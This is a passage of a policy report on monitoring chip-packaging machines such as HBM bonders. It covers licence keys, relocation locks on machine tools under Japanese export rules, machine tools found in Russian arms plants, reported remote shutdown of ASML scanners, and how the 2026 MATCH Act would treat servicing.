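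If a vendor sold 410 bonders but registered only 400, inspectors could not discover the omission by visiting the registered machines. They could instead compare the registered total with customs data, the vendor's audited revenue and purchases of parts that every bonder needs, such as heating elements. The register would omit all bonders from Chinese makers unless those companies joined it.

A confirmation of a machine's location also goes out of date. If inspections are annual and predictable, an owner could move a bonder the day after a visit and run it elsewhere for almost a year, long enough to stack the memory for up to 73,000 accelerators. Quarterly visits would cut that to about 18,000, and unannounced visits would make the move harder to plan. With a relocation detector, which stops a machine after a move until the vendor issues a code, the vendor could learn of the move as soon as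 the owner asked for the code.

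## Licence keys and locks that stop a machine when it is moved

If a bonder won't run without a code, an owner who could otherwise move or sell it unnoticed has to contact the vendor. A software licence requires a code when the customer buys a feature or when a one-year licence expires, and a relocation detector requires one when the machine is moved. The evidence about relocation detectors comes from metal-cutting machine tools, such as lathes and milling machines, not from bonders or grinders.

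### How a vendor ties software to one machine

A customer who buys a bonder without the option to track each chip may decide to add it later. The tracking software may already be on the machine, inactive until someone enters an option key. A well-made key works on only one machine.

To make the key, the vendor needs an identifier for the machine, such as a number stored in its control computer. The owner reads this number off the screen and sends it with the order. The vendor combines it with the option's name and any end date, then uses a secret number to compute a digital signature over the result, which serves as the key. When the owner types in the key, the bonder checks it against its own hardware using a second, public number, which can confirm the vendor's signatures but can't produce new ones. The check fails on any other bonder because the hardware identity is different.

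None of this requires a network, since the owner can give the vendor the computer's identity and receive the key by phone. The vendor gets a dated record of which buyer added which feature to which machine. But the key is tied only to the computer, so the bonder would keep working if its owner moved it abroad. If the computer failed, the owner would have to contact the vendor again, because the replacement would have a new identity and need new keys. A refurbisher who replaces an old bonder's control computer would also need new keys, at least if the next owner wants the paid options.

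With an expiring licence, the software stops working or loses some features after a set date. Each renewal of an annual licence gives the vendor a new sign that somebody intends to keep using the machine, whereas a permanent key gives it only one record.

An encrypted recipe locks the settings instead of the software. Whoever developed the process encrypts the recipe so that only chosen machines can read it. If the vendor distributes the keys, it knows which machines are allowed to run the process, but not how often they do. Memory makers would probably keep such keys themselves, so the vendor would learn nothing from them.

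| Method | When the vendor gains a record | What the record shows | Must the machine go online? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key tied to hardware | At purchase, or when the owner replaces the computer | Which machine, and who asked | No |
| Dormant option | When the customer pays for it | What the machine can now do | No |
| Expiring licence | At each renewal | Somebody wants to keep using it | No, if the vendor accepts renewal by file |
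| Encrypted recipe | When the vendor authorises a machine | Which machines may run the process | No |

### Licences on chipmaking tools and their resale

Advantest's *Introducing the new License Platform for V93000 Tester* describes licences that customers renew every year for a widely used chip tester. The testers obtain their licences from a server. Renewal is automatic if the server is connected to Advantest. Otherwise, the customer transfers a single file, so a plant with no outside connection can keep renewing its licences indefinitely.

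Advantest customers used to have to open a service ticket and pay a fee to move a licence to another site. They can now move it themselves at any hour. This is probably worse for a monitor, because an Advantest employee no longer has to handle each move. Advantest also offers "device specific licensing" but does not explain the term. In chip testing, "device" usually means the chip under test, so Advantest might learn from such a licence what a customer is making, which few other records show.

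There is less evidence for bonders and grinders. Besi may use a licence key to unlock the paid tracking options on its bonder, since that is an ordinary way to do it, but this is an inference. Any use of encrypted recipes in packaging is also an inference.

Some vendors use the software licence to keep control over resale. KLA's *Pre-installed Software License Terms* forbid customers to sell, lease or transfer the software on KLA inspection machines. The owner may be free to sell the hardware, but a buyer who wants to use it lawfully has to deal with KLA.

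ESI, an American maker of laser machines for the electronics industry, sets out how it handles used machines in its *System Relocation & Transfer Policy*. The buyer submits a transfer agreement and may have to pay a fee, which ESI can waive if the buyer signs up for a year of service. ESI then enters the buyer in its support database and updates the software once. It also invites anyone considering a used machine to ask about its serial number and history, so it evidently keeps these records.

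That database would be useful to a monitor, but it has gaps. A buyer who skips the procedure gets no support or upgrades, but nothing in the policy suggests that the machine stops working. Moves within a company are free of charge, and an owner with its own technicians has little reason to report them. ESI also refuses to license obsolete machines, so the oldest ones drop out of its records at an age when they are likely to be changing hands.

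Practice seems to vary between vendors. SEMI's *Secondary Market*, a checklist for buyers of used tools, includes questions about whether the software needs a licence, whether the maker requires registration and whether the buyer must contact the maker directly. Each question has a column for "unknown".

The trade is large enough that whole lines are sold. Metro Atlanta CEO's *ClassOne Equipment Acquires Major Semiconductor Fab's Complete Chip Manufacturing Line for Resale* (2022) reports that a dealer bought the equipment of a plant for wafer bumping, which adds solder contacts, and die preparation, which includes thinning and cutting. The machines, some of them from DISCO and Accretech (Tokyo Seimitsu's brand), were in production until the sale. The dealer offered warranties, parts and long-term service on some of its equipment. A buyer might therefore run such machines for years without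 contacting their makers, unless the software gave it a reason to.

### What happens when a locked machine moves

A relocation detector stops a machine from running after a sensor inside it registers that it has moved. To run it again, the owner asks the vendor for a code, and the vendor checks where the machine is before providing one.

The American machine-tool maker Haas publishes its procedure for unlocking a machine that has been moved, which it revised in November 2025. After a move, the machine shows an alarm called "Machine Moved". The owner contacts the local dealer, who opens a work order and supplies a reference code for a phone app. In the app, the owner enters the machine's serial number and photographs the front of the building with the company's name or address, the front of the machine, and the serial-number plate. Haas usually reviews the submission within one working day.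 If Haas is satisfied, the dealer can give the owner the unlocking code. Otherwise, Haas's export compliance staff ask for more information.

The German-Japanese company DMG MORI sends an employee instead. According to its *Export Control*, authorised staff first register the satellite coordinates of the machine's intended location and the name of the employee who will visit. The employee then takes a reading on site, which has to match the registered coordinates. This is slower and more expensive than photographs, but it is better evidence because a vendor employee has seen the machine in person.

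In Haas's procedure, the phone sends the information out and the owner can enter the code by hand. The machine can stay offline, which would make this one of the few channels that still works in an air-gapped plant.

A 2010 rule from Japan's economy ministry (METI), *輸出貿易管理令別表第１の２の項（１２）に掲げる貨物の輸出許可等に係る事前同意について*, officially defines the device and requires the maker to guarantee that the machine becomes unusable if it leaves the floor where it was first installed. This covers moves to another factory, another building on the same site or another storey. The maker controls the code but needs the exporter's consent before releasing it, and the exporter promises to check whether the user has broken any undertakings. A move across the same floor need not trigger the device, so an owner could shift a bonder from a declared line to an undeclared one beside it.

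Two other features of Haas's procedure would matter to a monitor. Haas can issue a code that turns the motion sensor off for five days, presumably for planned moves. A monitor would want the location checked again when the five days end, but the instructions don't mention a second check. Haas also requires a location check before it installs certain options on a machine already in use. Unlike an ordinary option key, a key issued on that condition is a record of where the machine was as well as what it can do.

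### From one lathe maker to an export rule

Vernyi reports in *Machine Tools as WMDs* that Marubeni Citizen-Cincom, Citizen's American lathe business, fitted detectors to machines bound for Asian countries in 2001 and made them standard on all its new machines in April 2007. The concern was that a lathe sold to an honest workshop could end up making parts for nuclear weapons in North Korea or Iran.

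The device reacts only when a machine is moved after installation, so it cannot stop an unlawful first sale. BIS, the export-control bureau of the US Commerce Department, charged Marubeni Citizen-Cincom with exporting a machine tool, serial number Z13823, to Mexico in October 2002 without the required licence. Detectors on exports to Asia would not have covered that machine, and having one fitted would not have prevented the export.

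Japan's government at first only encouraged makers to fit locks that stop a machine when it is moved. In *厳正な輸出管理の実施について*, a March 2007 notice to exporters, METI welcomed the introduction of such devices by some makers. That December, Yamazaki Mazak promised to fit them to every machine it made. Aerospace Manufacturing and Design called this "an industry first", although Citizen's detectors were by then six years old. American Machinist's *Yamazaki Initiative Supports Social Responsibility and Export Compliance* explains that Mazak's code changes with every move, so an owner can't reuse an old one.

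A foreign buyer of a controlled machine normally promises not to move it without the exporter's consent. METI later relaxed this requirement for machines with a detector. Under the 2010 rule, which replaced a notice of November 2009, the buyer's promise need not cover moves within the country that change neither the owner nor the user. The exporter instead gives consent later, when the owner asks for the code.

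In March 2014 the ministry went further and made detectors compulsory for "stock sales" (exports to a local dealer who has not yet found a final customer) to a group of destinations. In its complaint *東南アジア向けストック販売に関する規制強化の見直しについて* (2015), CISTEC, a Japanese export-control centre that speaks for manufacturers, acknowledges that the change also made stock sales to China and India possible for the first time. The latest concession, in METI's *外為法の安全保障貿易管理に係る改正* (2025), allows exporters to ship machine tools with detectors to some countries under a bulk licence instead of applying for each one.

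The 2025 changes also affect used machines. An exporter can use measurements of an individual machine tool to show that it is too imprecise to need an export licence. If the tool is less than 20 years old and the exporter is not its maker, the exporter must now check those measurements with the maker and notify the ministry. The maker therefore learns of some resales from Japan even if no detector trips.

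The Japan Machine Tool Builders' Association (JMTBA) issued two notices in June 2024. *Manage machine tools made in Japan with precaution* (2024) asks users to contact the supplier before they move, resell or export a machine. It also covers scrapping, bankruptcy, a merger, evacuation after a disaster and an order from the user's own government to move the machine. The notice for dealers, *Respond to end-users of machine tools made in Japan with precaution* (2024), asks for checks that mostly can't be done with a motion sensor. Whenever dealers visit a customer on other business, it asks them to confirm that the machine is still there, that nobody has altered it and that the same company still owns and uses it, and to find out whether another company in the building does military work.

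### What buyers and makers object to

Delay affects owners most directly. Boing Boing's *High-end CNC machines can't be moved without manufacturers' permission* (2014) reports that the owner of a Mori Seiki milling machine found that it locked itself after being moved and that getting permission could take a month. Readers replied that a bad service company had caused the delay and that a manufacturer's representative had offered to resolve it immediately.

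At the daily rate given earlier, an HBM bonder left idle for one working day while the chipmaker waits for a code would lose 200 accelerators' worth of memory, and one left idle for a month would lose 6,000. The chipmaker would want the agreement to set a maximum waiting time and require someone to be on duty to issue codes at night and at weekends.

Buyers also worry that a machine will be harder to resell if the next owner needs the maker's approval. Vernyi's *Mazak Makes a Stand on Export Control Compliance* reports that Brian Papke, the president of Mazak's American company, accepted that it might lose some sales for this reason but said it would not change its policy. For a monitor, one benefit of the lock is that it lowers the machine's price on the unofficial market.

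Boing Boing also claimed that manufacturers used the locks to help repossess machines from customers who had fallen behind on payments. One reader, who was planning to buy such a machine, had never seen a report of this and pointed out that a lock triggered by movement would be poorly suited to repossession. Chipmakers might still fear that a vendor or its government would withhold a code during an unrelated dispute.

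The manufacturers' objections were mostly about cost and competition. CISTEC wrote that a detector would make small lathes too expensive to compete. Only certain people may enter the code, so companies without a local service network had to send someone from Japan. Japanese makers already had heavier obligations after export than their Western rivals, and CISTEC considered it unfair to burden every dealer because some had broken their promises. It asked the ministry to exempt seven destinations, including Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia.

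The cost argument is much weaker for bonders, which are more expensive than small lathes. Competition is a more serious problem. If Dutch and Singaporean bonders had locks and Chinese ones did not, some buyers would choose the Chinese ones, including those a monitor most wanted to follow.

JMTBA and CISTEC's *移設検知装置のインセンティブに関する要望* (2021), a later request from manufacturers, concedes that machine tools account for most breaches of the undertakings foreign users sign. It proposes that an unauthorised move should not count as a breach if the detector has tripped and the machine can't cut metal. The exporter would prove this with photographs of the whole machine, the detector's status and the serial number. The reasoning is sound for a complete lathe that stays locked, but it would be less convincing for a bonder, which the owner could still strip for parts.

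### Machine tools in Russian weapons plants

Russia's weapons industry runs on imported machine tools. *From DMG Mori to Kalashnikov* (2025), by the Ukrainian research group StateWatch, reports that Ukraine's military intelligence identified nearly 1,400 Western machines at more than 160 plants. More than 80 per cent of them, or at least 1,100, had probably arrived before the full-scale invasion of 2022, judging by dated videos, leasing contracts and procurement papers. Their presence is therefore weaker evidence against relocation detectors than it first appears.

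The number of known machines is still growing. *Ukraine launches portal "Tools of war in the weapon of the aggressor"* (2024), published by the intelligence service GUR, reported 1,104 machines at 167 factories in August 2024. The total rose by about 300 over the next fourteen months, while the number of factories hardly changed. Analysts were probably finding more machines in plants they already knew about, although new deliveries to those plants could also explain the increase.

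StateWatch doesn't say how many of the machines had a detector, so the count can't be used to calculate a failure rate. Some machines never had a lock, others were never in a situation that would trip one, and some locks may have failed.

Many of the machines probably never had a relocation detector. Germany supplied about half of those identified, and the Japanese rule does not apply to German exports, though some German makers may fit detectors anyway. DMG MORI made more of the identified machines than any other company and had its own factory in the Russian city of Ulyanovsk. The company says on its export-control page that it equips all machines with satellite-based detectors, but in a reply to critics, DMG Mori (2024) said that it was still "expanding" their installation. Both statements can be true if "all" refers to new machines. In the same reply, the company says that employees in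 Russia sold 122 Russian-made machines without authority, but not whether those machines had detectors.

Buyers can also avoid the locks by importing another company's machine with a foreign control unit inside. ZN.UA's *Machine Tools for Iskanders* describes how Chinese manufacturers lawfully buy these units, the electronics that control a machine tool, from Fanuc of Japan and Siemens of Germany. They build their own machines around the units, and Russian distributors import the machines. A Japanese toolmaker's detector is not involved, because the finished machine is Chinese. A comparable route could exist for bonders if a vendor sold bonding heads or control systems separately.

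A working lock would also not have triggered on a machine that stayed where the vendor had installed it. Before 2022, companies could lawfully sell many of these machines to Russia, and according to StateWatch they often assumed a civilian use. A machine delivered to a weapons plant in 2015 may have stood on the same floor ever since. A motion sensor would also miss a change of ownership if the machine stayed in place. A decree of February 2024 transferred DMG MORI's Ulyanovsk factory to a state agency, and the factory resumed work for the defence industry within months.

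Cases where a lock failed are the hardest to find. StateWatch's *"Lost" Machines* (2025) reports that hundreds of lathes from the Japanese maker Tsugami have reached Russia, with deliveries worth $62 million, and that exports through Chinese suppliers rose sharply after the invasion. Japan's economy ministry has also found that Chinese companies resold precision machines to Russia, according to a Ukrainian official quoted in The Kyiv Independent's *Japan says Russian military obtained banned machine tools via Chinese firms*. It is unclear whether these machines had relocation detectors. If they did, either the vendor released an unlock code based on false information or someone defeated the lock.

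A state with enough engineers could also replace the whole control system, along with any lock inside it. ZN.UA cites documents in which companies of the Russian air-defence group Almaz-Antey plan to do this with Western machines, mainly to keep them in service. It also reports that Russian buyers still prefer Fanuc's controls, which suggests the replacements are not yet as good. Replacing the controls of a bonder would probably be harder, because the same software has to manage alignment, force and heat together.

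Another reason not to judge the locks by the Russian count is that investigators identify machines largely from videos of working factories, and a machine that its detector has stopped is unlikely to appear in one. Suppose that 50 locked machines moved without permission, and that 45 stayed locked and five ran again. The database might list the five and would probably miss the 45, so a lock that worked nine times out of ten would look like a complete failure. The 2021 request from the Japanese industry suggests that there are such missing cases, since it would make little sense unless some machines had moved without permission and then stayed locked, but it does not give a number.

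### Fitting a lock to a bonder or grinder

A relocation detector would probably suit a bonder technically, since the machine stays in one place for years and has a control computer that can prevent it from starting. A repairer commenting on Boing Boing's article said a machine tool needs full recalibration after a move. A bonder that must place chips within 2 micrometres presumably does too, so the code would add a step to a job that already takes some time.

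Satellite signals are weak inside large buildings, so a reading beside a bonder in a clean room may be impossible. An inspector or engineer could take the reading at the entrance and then check the machine's serial number, though this would not show which floor the machine was on. Earthquakes are a bigger problem, because a sensor that reacts to strong vibration might stop every bonder in a plant at once. If a tremor locked 50 bonders for one day, the lost output would be enough memory for 10,000 accelerators. Vendors could reduce this risk by allowing a quick release when many machines in one building lock within the same minute, followed by a visit.

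Export law gives governments a way to require detectors, but only for some machines. METI's rule defines the detector for "goods" in general, so Japan could probably apply the same approach to grinders from DISCO and Tokyo Seimitsu. South Korea, the Netherlands, Singapore and Austria would have to act on bonders. Even then, an export rule would miss domestic sales, such as a bonder that Hanmi sells to SK Hynix for a plant in South Korea. An agreement would have to cover every sale, as Mazak's policy did, and also apply to Chinese vendors.

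Replacing the machines already in use would take a long time. If 400 bonders have no lock, vendors add 100 locked ones each year and nobody scraps an old machine, 43 per cent of the fleet is locked after three years and 80 per cent after sixteen. The 400 and the 100 are assumptions, and the locked share would be higher among machines used for the tallest stacks, which may need newer and more accurate equipment. Vendors could also fit detectors during routine service, though chipmakers with a "copy exact" policy would resist that.

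| What a monitor wants to know | After a move | Between moves |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the machine? | Yes, once the owner asks for a code | Probably still on its floor, if it is running |
| Is it running? | Not until the code arrives | No information |
| What is it making? | No information | No information |
| Can anyone stop it? | Yes, by withholding the code | No |

A detector would thus provide good evidence of a machine's location but almost none of its production. It also gives somebody the power to stop the machine, though this power is narrower than a remote shutdown because it exists only after the owner has moved the machine. The Japanese rule already divides that power by requiring the exporter's consent before the maker releases a code. An agreement could add the monitor as a third party that sees every request, and set a deadline after which the maker releases the code unless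 the monitor has objected with reasons.

The lock would be most useful together with the vendors' registers. In the earlier example, inspectors could not account for 32 of 400 bonders. Suppose only 24 of the 32 have detectors. If the locks work, each of the 24 is either still on its registered floor, where one visit will find it, or unable to run. The other eight could be anywhere and stack the memory for up to 1,600 accelerators a day, so inspectors would visit the 24 registered addresses and spend most of their effort tracing the eight.

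## Remote shutdown and the effect of service bans on monitoring

A vendor that could send a stop command over a network could halt a machine that had never been moved, whereas a relocation detector stops a machine only after somebody has moved it. The best-known claim that chipmaking machines have such a "kill switch" comes from a 2024 news report about ASML's EUV scanners. No public report describes one in a bonder or grinder.

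A vendor's power to shut down machines remotely would affect monitoring even if the vendor never used it. An owner's simplest defence is to cut the connection, which may also carry the readings a monitor wants. A ban on servicing would also cut the vendor's contact with the machines, by ending its engineers' visits and remote sessions. The US Congress is considering restrictions on servicing foreign-made machines in Chinese chip plants.

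### What Bloomberg reported in May 2024

Bloomberg's story was about what would happen to Taiwan's most advanced chip factories if China invaded. In the version the Bangkok Post printed, two anonymous people said American officials had privately raised this concern. Two others said the Dutch government had asked ASML about the threat, and that ASML had reassured officials it could remotely disable the machines TSMC uses. They added that the Netherlands had run invasion simulations.

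The claim covered only EUV machines, which need regular servicing and updates. The sources said ASML could force a shut-off as part of that work. The story doesn't describe the mechanism. ASML might have a dedicated stop command, or it might misuse an ordinary maintenance function or an update. It is also unclear whether the shut-off would work on a machine that an invader had already disconnected.

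ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment. The White House National Security Council and the US defence and commerce departments did not respond. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, had earlier told CNN that an invasion would make the company's factory "non-operable". He did not mention a remote command in the words Bloomberg quoted, and a fab cut off from foreign parts, chemicals and engineers would stop without one.

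The evidence is anonymous sources' account of what ASML told a worried government, and ASML had a motive to be reassuring. The sources' less dramatic claim in the same story, that EUV machines soon stop working without ASML's spare parts because they need so much upkeep, is easier to believe.

News outlets changed the story in small ways when they retold it. The South China Morning Post's headline, *TSMC and ASML can remotely disable chip-making equipment*, attributes the remote power to TSMC as well. The article itself attributes it only to ASML, though it also says more loosely that both companies "have ways to disable" the machines, which TSMC's own staff could do by hand. Who holds the power matters to a monitor, because a switch that only the equipment's owner controls can't be used against that owner. The Bangkok Post's version opens by saying that "plans are in place", although the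 sources described an ability and some simulations, not an agreed plan.

### Four things people call a kill switch

A vendor could stop a machine by sending a live command, issuing a harmful update, letting a licence lapse or refusing to service it. Each method has different requirements, and the owner can defend against each in a different way.

A live command works only if the machine is connected when the vendor sends it. Besi offers remote control on some of its packaging machines, so an engineer in a support session could presumably stop one, but the operator could then restart it. A lasting shutdown would need software that blocks a restart until the vendor releases the machine, and no bonder vendor is known to have publicly described such software.

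A harmful update would damage or lock the machine's software. It could arrive over a network, with a visiting engineer or in a file that the owner installs, so even a machine with no outside connection could receive it. A careful owner would test each update on one bonder first and keep a copy of the old version, but a trigger with a long delay could get past that test. A vendor could probably use this method only once, because customers everywhere would then be afraid to install its updates, including security patches.

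An expiring licence can stop a machine, or disable some of its functions, if the owner doesn't renew it by a set date. This requires only a clock that the owner can't set back. Vendors already sell licences that expire, such as Advantest's yearly licences for chip testers, but there is no public evidence that a bonder stops working when its licence runs out. The owner would also know the date in advance and could use the remaining months to stack as much memory as possible.

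When a vendor withdraws service, it stops sending engineers, parts and updates, and the machine runs until something breaks that the owner can't repair. This is the most plausible way to shut down a bonder because it requires no special feature in the machine, but it's also the slowest and the hardest to predict.

The slower the method of shutdown, the more a machine can produce before it stops. Suppose a vendor decides to stop one bonder that can stack the memory for up to 200 accelerators a day, the ceiling used earlier. A successful live command stops it at once. If the owner installs updates every three months, a harmful update takes about 45 days on average to arrive, during which the bonder can stack the memory for up to 9,000 accelerators. A yearly licence has six months left on average, enough for up to about 36,500. If we assume the bonder lasts two years after the vendor withdraws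 service, it can stack the memory for up to 146,000.

| Method | What it needs | Evidence for packaging tools | Accelerators the bonder could still supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live command | A connection | Remote control on some products (Besi); no lasting shutdown documented | 0 |
| Harmful update | A connection, a visit or a file the owner trusts | None; technically plausible | About 9,000 |
| Lapsing licence | A clock the owner can't change | None for bonders; yearly licences on testers (Advantest) | About 36,500 |
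| Withdrawal of service | Time | Plausible for any machine that wears out | About 146,000 |

The waiting times are assumptions, but other numbers would probably give the same order. Only a live command is fast enough to stop production that a monitor has just discovered, but an owner can block it by unplugging a cable.

### Why owners who fear a shutdown disconnect

A remote link speeds up repairs but exposes the owner to the risk of a shutdown. Suppose remote support saves a bonder six days of downtime a year, and a hostile shutdown would last six months, or about 182 days. Expected downtime would be the same with or without the link if the chance of a shutdown were 6 in 182 each year, or about 3 per cent. An owner who thinks the risk is higher would have reason to disconnect. A large memory maker might disconnect even if the risk were much lower, because a dispute between governments could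 stop all its bonders on the same day.

An owner can suspect that a machine has a shutdown feature without proof that one exists. A vendor would find it hard to prove that its software contains no hidden command, and the 2024 story gave owners of other foreign chipmaking machines a reason to wonder whether theirs could be shut down remotely.

Buying domestic machines is a more thorough defence than disconnecting foreign ones, and it leaves a monitor with less information. The vendor of a disconnected foreign bonder still has its serial number on record, but no foreign vendor has a record of a Chinese bonder in a Chinese plant.

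There is some evidence of a shift towards domestic tools, though little of it is about packaging. Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, reports that ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said limiting sales would only make Chinese rivals build their own tools faster. Dassen has an obvious interest in that argument. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, a newsletter analysis based partly on conversations with people in government and industry, judges that Chinese etching and deposition tools are already at or near the level that advanced chips require, and predicts that a service ban would speed up their adoption. Chinese lithography is much further behind.

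China also has suppliers of packaging machines. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) names ten toolmakers as crucial to China's military-linked chip industry. Of these, Piotech also makes wafer bonders and Hwatsing also makes wafer-thinning machines. A plant that wanted to avoid foreign vendors could therefore start with these two companies, although being on the list does not show that their machines can handle HBM.

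No public account describes a Chinese packaging plant that unplugged or replaced a foreign bonder because it feared a remote shutdown. Even if purchases of Chinese bonders rose sharply, the motive would be hard to establish, because price, government policy and export controls also encourage plants to buy them. Chinese memory makers have reportedly built up large stocks of scanners, but this suggests a fear that sales will end, not a fear of remote shutdown.

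An agreement could reduce the fear of remote shutdown by separating access to a machine's readings from the ability to stop it. The factory could send its counts to the monitor and leave the vendor's remote control switched off. The owner would still depend on the vendor for parts, but would have less reason to cut off the readings.

### What the MATCH Act would count as servicing

The current dispute about servicing concerns the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, which members of both parties introduced in April 2026. The bill would press allied countries to match American export controls on chipmaking equipment and, if they didn't, extend American rules to their companies' machines.

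Servicing is one of the main gaps the sponsors want to close. According to ChinaTalk, American rules already bar KLA, Lam Research and Applied Materials from servicing tools in advanced Chinese fabs, while ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron may still do so. Applied Materials sells the Kinex hybrid bonder, so its engineers probably couldn't service one in such a fab today. No other documented packaging tool is as close to being covered by the existing American ban.

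The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) defines servicing broadly. It counts work on a whole machine or on its parts, whether an engineer does it on site or over a network, and its examples range from installing, calibrating and repairing a machine to finding faults, training staff and "updating software or firmware". The House bill uses the same definition. Remote support sessions and software updates would therefore count. Phone advice on how to clean a bonding head would apparently count too, since the definition includes technical assistance.

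The definition is less clear about the channels a monitor would use. An engineer who issues an unlock code after a bonder has moved is probably giving technical assistance. An option key that turns on dormant software may count as customisation. A vendor that only receives a daily placement count arguably isn't servicing anything. Nobody has tested these readings, and a cautious vendor might drop all contact to avoid a penalty. The owner would also have little reason to keep sending data to a company that could no longer help it.

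Under the Senate bill, the US government would have 60 days to list the equipment and plants it covers, and allies would have 150 days to adopt matching controls. The government could extend that deadline once, by up to 90 days. If an ally still had not acted, the commerce secretary would have to require a licence for servicing its machines at covered Chinese plants, with a policy of denying applications.

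### Whether bonders at CXMT would be covered

None of the versions mentions bonders by name. The rules may cover a bonder at CXMT, China's main DRAM maker, depending on which plant it is in and what it contains.

The Senate text covers any facility owned or operated by the companies listed in an earlier defence law, which ChinaTalk identifies as SMIC, CXMT and YMTC. That should include a building where CXMT only stacks and packages memory. *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, a press release from the House sponsor's office, describes the rule as covering all fabs run by CXMT, including servicing and technical support. "Fabs" is narrower than "any facility", but the text of the bill would determine which sites are covered.

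The bonder itself would have to be an "applicable item". That term covers foreign products with any American content, as well as products containing integrated circuits presumed to come from American technology, software or equipment. A bonder's control computer contains many such circuits, so most bonders, including those from Besi in the Netherlands, would almost certainly qualify.

The Senate text could still leave a gap because its servicing rule applies only to machines under the jurisdiction of an "allied supplier country", meaning one that makes equipment on the government's list. The Netherlands and Japan clearly qualify. South Korea, Singapore and Austria, where other packaging machine vendors are based, would qualify only if they make something on the list. The House bill as introduced has no such limit and applies to all servicing of any applicable item in a covered plant.

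A separate set of rules would restrict certain equipment throughout China, except at existing plants owned and run by companies based outside the countries of concern. The Senate's minimum list of this equipment includes immersion scanners and the tools that etch and fill the vertical wiring holes in memory wafers, but not bonders or grinders. The government could add them if it found that Chinese makers could not meet 75 per cent of demand from China and the other countries of concern with comparable machines. Without that finding, a foreign vendor might lose contact with its bonders at CXMT but keep servicing the same model at an independent packaging company.

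That company might be stacking memory for CXMT. As introduced, the House bill covers plants "manufacturing at the direction of" a listed company, which seems to include contractors. The Senate text covers companies that have a joint venture, collaboration agreement or similar arrangement with a listed company, so it might not cover an ordinary packaging contract.

### How the bill has changed

The House Foreign Affairs Committee rewrote the bill before voting on it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) gives allies 240 days instead of 150, with one extension of up to 60 days. It still requires a licence for servicing at covered plants but drops the explicit policy of refusal. A later clause would partly offset that change by requiring officials to certify that they review applications for servicing "under the same standard" as applications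 for exports, which are presumptively refused.

The rewritten text also makes the coverage of CXMT less certain. It covers facilities of the companies in the earlier defence law only where American controls on the user or the use already applied on 1 January 2026. If that condition applies to each facility rather than to the whole company, a separate CXMT packaging plant might not be covered. The rewritten text also drops the clause on contractors. A contractor would be covered if it produces advanced chips itself, but it is arguable whether stacking another company's chips counts as production.

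| Version | Time for allies to act | Servicing at covered plants | CXMT's own packaging plant | Contractor stacking for CXMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House, as introduced | 150 days | Licence needed, refused as policy | Covered | Probably covered |
| Senate | 150 days | Licence needed, refused as policy | Covered | Depends on its ties to CXMT |
| House committee | 240 days | Licence needed, probably refused | Depends on existing controls | Probably not covered |

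The committee also removed a blanket ban on one kind of etching tool from the equipment rules, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*. The legislation tracker BillTrack50 reports that the committee approved the bill by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April 2026. ChinaTalk calls the House and Senate versions identical in substance, but the House bill would expire after five years and the Senate text has no end date.

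The sponsors then turned to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In June, Baumgartner offered an amendment that would have inserted a slightly revised version of the committee's text into the House bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). The revised text keeps the 240 days and the licence for servicing, and lets officials send some of their reports to Congress in confidence. The House passed its bill in July, while the Senate's was stalled (Breaking Defense, *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate*, 2026).

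Negotiations were continuing in early December. Darroch (2026), in *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act*, expected a vote that month. A day later, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, considered the proposal too broad. He thought it might be left out of the defence bill and delayed until the next year if Congress could not amend it in time. He still expected enough political support for further restrictions on exporting chip technology to China.

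The Dutch government objects mainly to the American claim of jurisdiction. Its foreign ministry told Politico that measures reaching beyond a country's borders are "unacceptable between partners", Stanciuc reports. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said that the Netherlands decides its own export policy, and cut short an official visit to Qatar to argue the case in Washington. The Netherlands also has a financial stake. Darroch reports that JP Morgan cut its forecast of ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 per cent because of the expected restrictions.

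The Dutch objection would apply equally to an American order that Besi hand over its service records. A monitor would be more likely to get those records through an agreement the Netherlands has signed than through a rule Washington imposes on Dutch companies.

IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) describes decrees that China adopted in 2026. Under them, a foreign company that drops a contract because of another country's sanctions risks severe punishment. A vendor with a service contract at a Chinese memory plant could therefore break Chinese law by obeying an American ban on sending engineers there.

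### Does ending service slow China down?

The case for ending service rests on how much the machines depend on it. ChinaTalk explains that ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at fabs to calibrate tools, replace parts and prevent faults. It cites unnamed experts who think all the tools would be inoperable within a year without these staff. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, expects a slower decline and says Huawei's existing machines could become obsolete within a few years. On this view, every repair by an ASML engineer helps a Chinese fab make more AI chips.

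ChinaTalk also explains why this may not happen. Many of the engineers who service foreign tools in China are Chinese, and some work for local subcontractors. If their employers left, the fabs could hire them. Parts would be harder to replace than engineers. A scanner needs new lasers from time to time, and it's unclear whether the bill would stop independent suppliers such as Japan's Gigaphoton from delivering them. A Chinese company, Beijing RSLaser, might eventually supply a substitute, and unauthorised makers of spare parts are common in the industry.

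The existing American restrictions, which began in October 2022, offer a partial test. Bloomberg's examination of a Huawei phone released in 2023 found a chip made with older ASML scanners and tools from two American suppliers, so Chinese production evidently did not collapse at once. But this evidence covers only about a year, and Dutch and Japanese engineers could still work in the same fabs, help that the MATCH Act would remove.

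Some opponents argue that ending service would benefit China. The pseudonymous lithography engineer who says that ASML's scanners keep logs that fabs cannot read fears that a ban would expose this data to Chinese toolmakers. This may be because a fab now has good reason to leave the closed parts of a scanner alone, since it could lose ASML's support by tampering with them. A ban would remove that deterrent, so the fab might invite a Chinese toolmaker to open the machine. IO+'s October article reports a similar warning from critics that Chinese chipmakers could take apart, modify and copy the scanners they already own.

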